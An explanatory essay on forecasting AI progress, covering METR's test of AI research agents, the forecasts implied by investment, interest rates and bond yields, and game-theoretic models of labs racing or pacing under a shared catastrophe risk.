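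METR has tested research output directly, using a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors did about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimized version, and that they made only small contributions. The agents found some cheap improvements early, but Cunningham and colleagues say the agents' progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The estimate for humans came mainly from interviews with two contributors, and the contest is a single, narrow task. Still, the result suggests that running more agents for longer won't by itself keep the loop going.

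Uneven progress could also produce a brief acceleration. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

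### How much capability an input buys

The simplest way to turn growth in compute into a forecast of what AI can do is to assume that time horizons will keep doubling each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. Under that assumption, if training spending grew only 23% a year, progress would fall to 62% of its present pace, and METR's doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to about 5.8. Growing from a working week to a working month takes about two doublings, so the slowdown would delay that by less than five months. Growing from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 33 months instead of 20. A spending limit that began now would therefore affect forecasts of the 2030s much more than the claim that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028.

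But this exchange rate has not been stable. Training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, yet the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Someone who had correctly predicted the growth in compute could still have underestimated progress by more than half. The figure of 6.5 that Cunningham and colleagues use overestimates progress. Applied to 15.6-fold growth in effective compute, it gives about 18 points a year, rather than 14.

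The compute an ability requires is even harder to estimate when no AI yet has that ability. In 2023 Epoch AI built a model to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model projected spending, hardware and algorithms much as above, and capped the cost of a training run at a small share of world output. Epoch AI based its estimate of the compute required on how much text an expert would have to read to tell a model's scientific writing from a human's. It polled its own staff on that amount and used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The resulting forecast had a median of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

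## What investment reveals about expected progress

Spending on chips and data centers may reflect how much AI progress the people who approve it expect. Sarma and colleagues call the investment of the large technology firms an "implicit forecast". Executives at these firms have seen unreleased models and know what customers are ordering. Unlike people answering a survey, they also lose money if they are wrong.

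The largest earlier AI boom, in the 1980s, was in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by hand. Its most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. The large technology firms now invest hundreds of times that amount every year. Although this compares one project with a whole industry, far more money is clearly at stake now. The amount invested does not show which outcomes the companies are betting on.

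### What the spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much AI must have improved for the spending to break even. It treats Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle as the AI sector. In its model, the amount of equipment a firm wants is proportional to the firm's productivity.

The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If a quarter of their equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and this investment only replaced it, they owned $620 billion worth. Suppose productivity then rose to m times its old level. The firms would replace one year's losses and expand their equipment to m times the old amount, then replace a quarter of the larger amount in each of the next three years:

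total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Wachter and Wachter put total investment from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. Their own estimate for 2027 accounts for 44% of that total, but m would still be about 2.4 if spending in 2027 stayed at its 2026 level.

A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity adds only about 5% to the whole US economy by 2030, because the sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who added up the tasks AI could take over, predicted a far smaller gain of about 0.7% in productivity across the economy in ten years.

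In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI sector produces about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027, far less than some executives predict. Dario Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. The sector would have to grow another 22-fold to reach that. The spending therefore fits a belief that AI will be a large and profitable industry, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will replace most human work.

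Wachter and Wachter also give a much wider range, from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030. Any growth above 5 points depends on further jumps in productivity, and they assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty, and they cite industry forecasts as a reason to expect more jumps. The upper part of the range is therefore not independent support for those forecasts.

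### Other reasons to spend

A company might spend heavily on AI because it fears that a rival will get there first. Suppose that a rival's breakthrough would cost the company 2,000, and that spending 100 now would prevent the loss. If p is the probability of the breakthrough, spending is worthwhile when

p × 2,000 > 100, or p > 5%

An executive who was 90% sure the technology wouldn't arrive would still approve the spending. If the spending had only an even chance of preventing the loss, the threshold for approving it would be a 10% probability that the technology arrives. Either way, outsiders learn only that the company's estimate is above the threshold, which falls as the possible loss grows.

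Competition can also make companies spend more as a group than they could earn. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth 1,000 in profit, and each thinks it has a 30% chance of winning all of it. Each can justify spending up to 300. If all five do, they spend 1,500 and together lose 500, even if the technology works as well as they hoped.

Wachter and Wachter recognize this problem and repeat their calculation for each firm separately, as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a firm that expected to double its business by taking customers from rivals would also want twice as much equipment, even if AI didn't improve.

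Another possibility is that the companies had few better uses for their cash. A few firms were earning more than they could usefully invest in their older businesses, so AI only had to look slightly better than buying back shares or holding bonds. This explanation was better in 2024 than it is now, because the five firms' spending now exceeds the cash from their operations, and spare cash doesn't explain why a company would borrow to build data centers.

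Forecasts can also increase spending through a feedback loop called reflexivity. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such predictions attract investors, whose money pays for larger models, which make the next prediction more believable. Some of the resulting progress is real, because money does buy better AI. But if investors funded Anthropic because they believed its prediction, their investment is not independent evidence for it.

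### How much to update

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the companies have good grounds for expecting transformative AI soon. If they do, heavy spending is 90% likely. The outsider also has to estimate how likely the same spending would be if they didn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

Here q is the chance of heavy spending without good grounds. If q is 60%, because fear of rivals and the other motives would often be enough to cause such spending, the probability rises only from 20% to 27%. If q is 10%, the probability rises to 69%.

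The defensive case suggests that q is closer to 60%, since a company needs only a weak belief in rapid progress to justify spending. Heavy borrowing is some reason to put q lower. Outsiders also shouldn't update separately on each company's spending, because the companies watch one another, and a firm that spends because its rivals do adds almost no new information. If five companies' decisions were independent, they would raise a 20% estimate to 65% even with q at 60%.

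### Interest rates

Bond investors have less reason to join an AI race, so their expectations could provide a more independent test. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expecting transformative AI would raise long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation). People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. With less saving, borrowers would have to pay more. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

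r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. A risk of extinction raises ρ. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly argued that the probability was low. Rates have not come close to 31% since. Wachter and Wachter give a yield (the annual return to a buyer) of 2.7% on 30-year inflation-linked US bonds in 2026.

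But a rate of 31% applies only if investors are certain of explosive growth. A bond's price reflects every future that investors consider possible. If transformative AI arrives well before the bond pays out, its holder is either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters, so almost all of the bond's value comes from the other futures. If investors give this outcome a probability of p, the bond's price is about (1 − p) times what it would otherwise be. For a bond that pays out in h years, this raises the yield by about −ln(1 − p)/h.

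| Chance of transformative AI well before a 30-year bond pays out | Rise in yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.4 |

If the yield would have been 2% without the prospect of transformative AI, a yield of 2.7% implies a probability of about 19%. If it would have been 2.7% anyway, the implied probability is zero. Nobody knows which baseline is right, so the yield is strong evidence against near certainty but doesn't show whether the probability is small or moderate.

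Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. On average, when forecasters expected one more percentage point of growth, real rates were about half a point higher. But expected growth usually explained less than 10% of the variation in rates, and never more than 27%. The researchers also promised evidence from patents that growth expectations cause rates to rise, but they had not finished that part of the draft.

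#### Objections to the interest-rate test

In *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), the economics blog Marginal Revolution argued, among other objections, that investors rarely capture most of the gains from fundamental inventions ("Was Gutenberg a billionaire?") and that real rates seem to have fallen over the centuries despite periods of high productivity. Chow and colleagues reply that much of the long decline may reflect a falling risk of government default.

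People who argue that expectations of rapid AI progress would raise interest rates accept some exceptions. Great uncertainty about growth could make people save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. Rates might also stay low if people care mainly about having more than their neighbors, or if new products keep extra money as valuable as before. Extinction risk would still raise rates in these last two cases.

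*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), also on Marginal Revolution, quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if AI enriches shareholders while others expect to lose income and buy safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite, because households competed to build wealth before AI arrived. Whether expected AI progress raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on who gains from AI and how people prepare for it.

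In *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026), by contrast, the journalist Matthew Klein thinks real rates are too low if another productivity boom is coming. He bases this on the boom that began in the mid-1990s, when US output per hour grew 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from an earlier trend of 1.7%. Investors may not expect another boom, or they may be making a mistake.

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, though they might seem a more direct measure. They would fall if investors feared extinction, and a government might seize the profits from transformative AI. Even safe, profitable growth could lower share prices. A simple formula values a share at its yearly dividend divided by (r − g), where g is now also the growth rate of dividends. With ρ at 1% and σ at 0.5, raising growth from 1% to 3% raises the interest rate from 3% to 7%. This doubles r − g from 2% to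 4%, which halves the share's value.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies changes in interest rates rather than their level. It examines US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

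To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random sets of dates 5,000 times, matching the number of real releases in each year. For changes between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, the figure rose to 13%. A different test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% for the shorter period and 15% for the longer one. The evidence for a short-term fall is therefore reasonably good, but it is weaker over the longer period.

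They also used the forecasting site Metaculus to judge whether each release signaled faster or slower AI progress. For 17 releases, the users' median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of the release, and for the other 13 it moved later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. News of faster AI progress therefore coincided with lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

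In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi translate the average fall into a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth. The fall could instead mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Taken literally, the first estimate implies that 30 such drops would have reduced expected growth by about 1.5 points a year, which is hard to believe because it is most of a rich country's normal growth.

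Yields could fall for other reasons even if investors expect faster growth. AI could shift wealth in the way Maresca describes, or give rich households more money to save. It could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

Their earlier paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), predicted that yields would move unusually far around releases, but not always in the same direction. It found movements of ordinary size that tended to be downward. Large movements would have been better evidence that releases taught investors something important. The two papers suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but don't indicate when those investors expect it to transform the economy.

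### Past investment booms

Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. During Britain's railway boom of the 1840s, companies raised money for far more lines than could earn a profit. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network more than doubled in length. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not return to its peak until 2015, but people kept moving their shopping, work and conversations online.

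Telecom companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s by laying much more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of telecom investment at about 1.5% of the US economy. The five AI firms' investment equaled 1.2% in 2025 and is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, although some of it is abroad and some is unrelated to AI.

The technology outlasted its investors partly because railways and cables last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and use them. AI chips lose value much faster. Wachter and Wachter assume a useful life of four years for servers and chips, so most of those bought in 2026 would be obsolete by 2030. Buildings and power connections would last longer. A crash in AI investment could therefore slow progress more than the telecom crash slowed the internet, because developers would soon need new chips and have less money to buy them.

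### Revenue as a check

Revenue is a useful check on spending because it shows what customers will pay for existing AI. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Anthropic announced annualized revenue of $30 billion in the spring of 2026.

More recent revenue figures are much higher but come from unnamed sources. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for September, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's for the end of July. All of these figures scale up revenue from a shorter period to a full year, so they are not either company's actual revenue for any year.

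| Company | Annualized revenue | Date | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion | 2025 | Finance chief |
| OpenAI | Near $70 billion | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | $30 billion | Spring 2026 | The company |
| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | July 2026 | One unnamed source |

Wachter and Wachter's assumptions can be used to roughly estimate how much revenue the spending requires. In their model, the value of the five firms' equipment grows from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion by the end of 2027. The firms need a 15% annual return on the extra $1,050 billion of equipment and must replace a quarter of it each year. The extra equipment must therefore bring in 40% of its value, or about $420 billion, each year after running costs.

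If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $135 billion a year, roughly a third of that amount. Most of this revenue can't go towards equipment because the two companies also have to pay staff and cover other costs. But the five firms have other sources of AI income, including cloud customers and better-targeted advertising. If revenue keeps growing this fast, the gap could close within a few years.

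Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to the $30 billion it announced in 2026. Another three years at that pace would bring it to $9 trillion, about 8% of the world economy, and three more would bring it to 24 times the size of the world economy. The growth must slow sharply before then, but the revenue figures alone are not enough to predict when.

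Revenue is also weaker evidence when suppliers finance their own customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the arrangement has paid for any AI. The investment may still turn out well, but the sales reflect the chip maker's hopes as much as the demand for AI.

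Amazon is in a similar position because it has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on large commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI to use its chips. Some of the demand behind Amazon's data centers therefore depends on whether AI developers can keep raising money. Some Oracle customers pay in advance or supply their own chips. These arrangements are better evidence of demand because the customers take on more of the risk, although they may also be using investors' money.

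Payments from businesses and consumers who have no stake in AI companies are the strongest evidence of demand. These payments count against the fear that customers won't pay for AI, but they don't show that transformative AI is close. Software that helps programmers and office workers could earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without being able to replace them.

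## Game-theoretic models of AI competition

A company that fears a rival may spend heavily on AI even if it doubts that the technology will arrive soon. Game theorists model this kind of reasoning to forecast how fast competing developers will move. They write down what each developer gains or loses under every combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium. The same two firms may race or move more slowly, depending on gains and losses that nobody has measured.

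### A game between two firms

Take the earlier example of two AI companies that each earn 3 if both pace and 2 if both race, while a lone racer earns 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Now add a possible disaster that wipes out both companies' earnings. Its probability is d if both race, d/2 if only one does, and zero if both pace. The expected payoffs are then:

- Both pace: 3 each.
- One races: 4 × (1 − d/2) = 4 − 2d for the racer, and 1 − d/2 for the other.
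- Both race: 2 × (1 − d) = 2 − 2d each.

If the rival paces, pacing is at least as good as racing when 3 ≥ 4 − 2d, which means d ≥ 1/2. If the rival races, racing is at least as good as pacing when 2 − 2d ≥ 1 − d/2, which means d ≤ 2/3. So the only equilibrium is for both to race when d is below 1/2, and for both to pace when d is above 2/3. When d is between 1/2 and 2/3, both outcomes are equilibria.

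| d | If the rival paces: pace / race | If the rival races: pace / race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 / 3.4 | 0.85 / 1.4 | Both race |
| 0.6 | 3 / 2.8 | 0.7 / 0.8 | Both race, or both pace |
| 0.8 | 3 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 | Both pace |

When d is 0.3, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, regardless of what the other does, yet both would earn more if both paced than if both raced. When d is 0.6, they are in a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other, so both will race if they expect each other to race and pace if they expect each other to pace.

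Incentives alone can't settle which of these happens, but they do determine how much trust pacing requires. Let p be the probability a company gives to its rival pacing. Compared with racing, pacing gains 2d − 1 if the rival paces and loses 1 − 1.5d if it races. Pacing is therefore the better bet if

p > 2/d − 3

At d = 0.55, a company must be at least 64% confident that its rival will pace. The required confidence falls to 33% at d = 0.6 and 8% at d = 0.65. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier well before it makes racing irrational.

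Some executives talk as if they were in the coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would race even if it were sure its rivals would hold back, so Hassabis's answer fits a coordination game better, though it was easy to give because he did not expect to face that situation.

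### When slowing down alone removes little of the danger

The worked game assumes that one racer creates half as much danger as two. If the probability of disaster is instead d whether one company races or both do, a company facing a racing rival gets 2 × (1 − d) by racing and 1 × (1 − d) by pacing. Racing has twice the payoff at every d below 1, so it remains stable however high the danger. Pacing is also stable when 3 ≥ 4 × (1 − d), or d ≥ 1/4, but there is no longer a range of d in which only pacing is stable.

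A similar cancellation occurs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to succeed takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever caused it. That harm therefore doesn't affect the comparison between going first and going second, so the players deploy at the same point however bad the catastrophe would be. The worse it would be, the wider the range of conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region". Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't serve as effective warnings, because they leave the prize unchanged.

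Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game if misaligned AI would do enough harm. Tan explains that their players choose before a race has begun, whereas the rival in Tan's model is already racing. The altered two-firm game produces both results, because danger cancels out of a firm's choice if the rival races but not if it paces. The finding that danger cannot deter a race therefore depends on assuming that the rival will race anyway.

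Companies may race to build artificial general intelligence even if they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms do this when the market is above a critical size. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

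The severity of the disaster also affects when pacing and racing are stable. In the worked game, a disaster leaves each company with zero, so each loses only its earnings. If the disaster also does each company further harm worth L, pacing becomes stable at d = 2/(4 + L), and racing stops being stable at d = 2/(3 + L).

| Further harm L | Pacing is stable above | Racing is stable below |
|---|---|---|
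| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 6.1% |

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this harm the central variable in a game between two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they vary how much worse the catastrophe would be than simply losing the race. They also vary how far one state is ahead and how much the winner gains. Four situations result:

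- If the perceived cost of catastrophe is very high, both states pause.
- If it is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.
- In a middle range, both outcomes are stable and the result depends on trust.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other, with less to lose, races to catch up.

The seven researchers argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, for instance, supported the finding that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But in the model, only the states' own view of the danger matters, and public opinion may not change it. Two of the researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

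### More teams and more information

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford University paper published in a journal in 2016. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

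Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the cost balance when

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to cause the disaster through carelessness.

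Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability increases the danger because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to move faster. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same moderate level of caution.

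Both effects have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five. Making capabilities public can also reduce the risk when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot. For two teams with μ and e both at 0.5, it lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%.

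In the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they favour speed more when the same resources are split among more firms. This supports the usual worry about more competitors, but it doesn't imply that governments should restrict computing power. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources may let them put more into both safety and speed, according to the University of Chicago article.

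The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and then find out who won. They can't respond to a rival by slowing down when it does or punishing it for speeding up, so the model leaves out the main way information could help.

### Racing ahead of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change their development speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the running total of its past speeds. The frontier is the capability of the more capable firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

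There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur, with a hazard rate that may rise as the frontier gets further ahead. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits.

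The calculation is simplest if the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and suppose they start level with each other and with the threshold. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

- pacing along the threshold forever: 1/(r − g × (α − β))
- racing forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at or above the lower cutoff, (1 − g) × (α − β). The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival never slows down. Staying at the threshold for a while lets the leader avoid the hazard λ but reduces its profit growth by (1 − g) × α. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile even against this rival if λ is larger than (1 − g) × α.

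This gives three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. These results cover strategies that depend only on current capabilities and the safety threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing would have the same value.

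In an invented example, racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, a rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, safety advances at half speed, and firms discount the future at 15% a year. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
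| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing |

In the first row the firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so competition has not trapped them. The rest of society might still prefer pacing, since a 3% hazard gives a 26% chance of disaster in ten years. In the middle rows both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with other parameters in which a slight leader earns 0.3396 by waiting for a determined racer to catch up and 0.3448 by racing at once. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

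Faster progress on safety favors pacing, because firms then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed in the invented example, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%. Patience also favors pacing if the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms care more about the severe danger late in a race.

The firms' choice also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 8%, firms that are level with each other but already well above the threshold prefer to keep racing if safety would take more than about 2.3 years to catch up with them. They would lose too much growth by waiting, and would still be exposed to danger in the meantime. A forecaster who knew the exact hazard would therefore still need to know how far capabilities were ahead of safety.

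#### Hidden capabilities

Companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only once it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly exceeds a shared pace can race for L years before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) × L, which the rival cannot close even if it races from then on.

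Pacing holds only if this lead is worth less than what the firm loses in the race that follows. In the invented example, pacing fails even without a lag if the hazard is below 5% a year. It can withstand a lag of up to about one year at a hazard of 5.5%, two years at 6% and eight years at 8%. At 10% or more, it holds whatever the lag. Hidden capabilities therefore threaten pacing most when the hazard is only just high enough to support it.

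With any lag, both firms racing also remains an equilibrium, however high the hazard. If a firm's rival is level with it and racing, the rival will push the frontier forward anyway, so a firm that slows down gives up profit without making anyone safer. The firms might avoid this by letting outsiders, such as evaluators from METR, watch their internal research and report what they see.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that better monitoring does not always help. In its model, a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which the hazard has caught up with the percentage growth in profit from continuing. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster occurs, because a firm that stopped first would lose ground long before its rival noticed.

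Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better. Each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

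These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two concern different information. A team can be tempted to cut corners if it knows how capable a rival is, but knowing whether the rival has kept to an agreed pace lets a firm make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. An outside evaluator could report whether firms are keeping to the pace without publishing everything about their capabilities, although checking the pace usually involves measuring capability.

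### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition might speed up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Knowledge about safety builds up over time and makes each later stage less dangerous. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. One lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

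In the model, when the three labs race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all follow a common rule that sets the same share of computing power for research, chosen to maximize their joint value, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. The rule gives research only 0.06% of computing power, but research still continues because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of it is more than they had in total at the start.

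A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Under the common rule, a 0.25-point fall in cumulative hazard is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab that delays also loses some of its chance at the prize, so it needs a further fall of 2.5 points, or 2.75 in total. By slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the danger that all three labs could remove together. It therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75 points, or about 8.3.

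Gan separates the contest for the prize from the shared hazard by removing each in turn:

| Case | Required fall in hazard (points per month) | Research share | Takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest, but each lab counts its danger in full | 2.75 | 3.1% | About 37 | 33% |
| Shared hazard, but no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
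| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the shared-hazard problem is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply, since the threefold factor applies to the value of the prize as well as to earlier profits. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. So even within the model, which force matters more depends on the order of removal and on how likely catastrophe is under racing.

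The model cannot be used as evidence that companies race, because it assumes that they do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Nobody has measured how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, so Gan set that sensitivity to the value that made the labs in the model choose the assumed 50%. At that value, a lab with a one-year head start has 2.5 times its rival's odds. The takeoff would take 29 months with half that sensitivity and 15 months with twice as much. If racing carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no sensitivity would produce the assumed speed.

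The model is more useful for working out what would happen if labs did race at that speed. If one lab alone cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as under the common rule. By contrast, the University of Chicago article says that rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, and otherwise they speed up.

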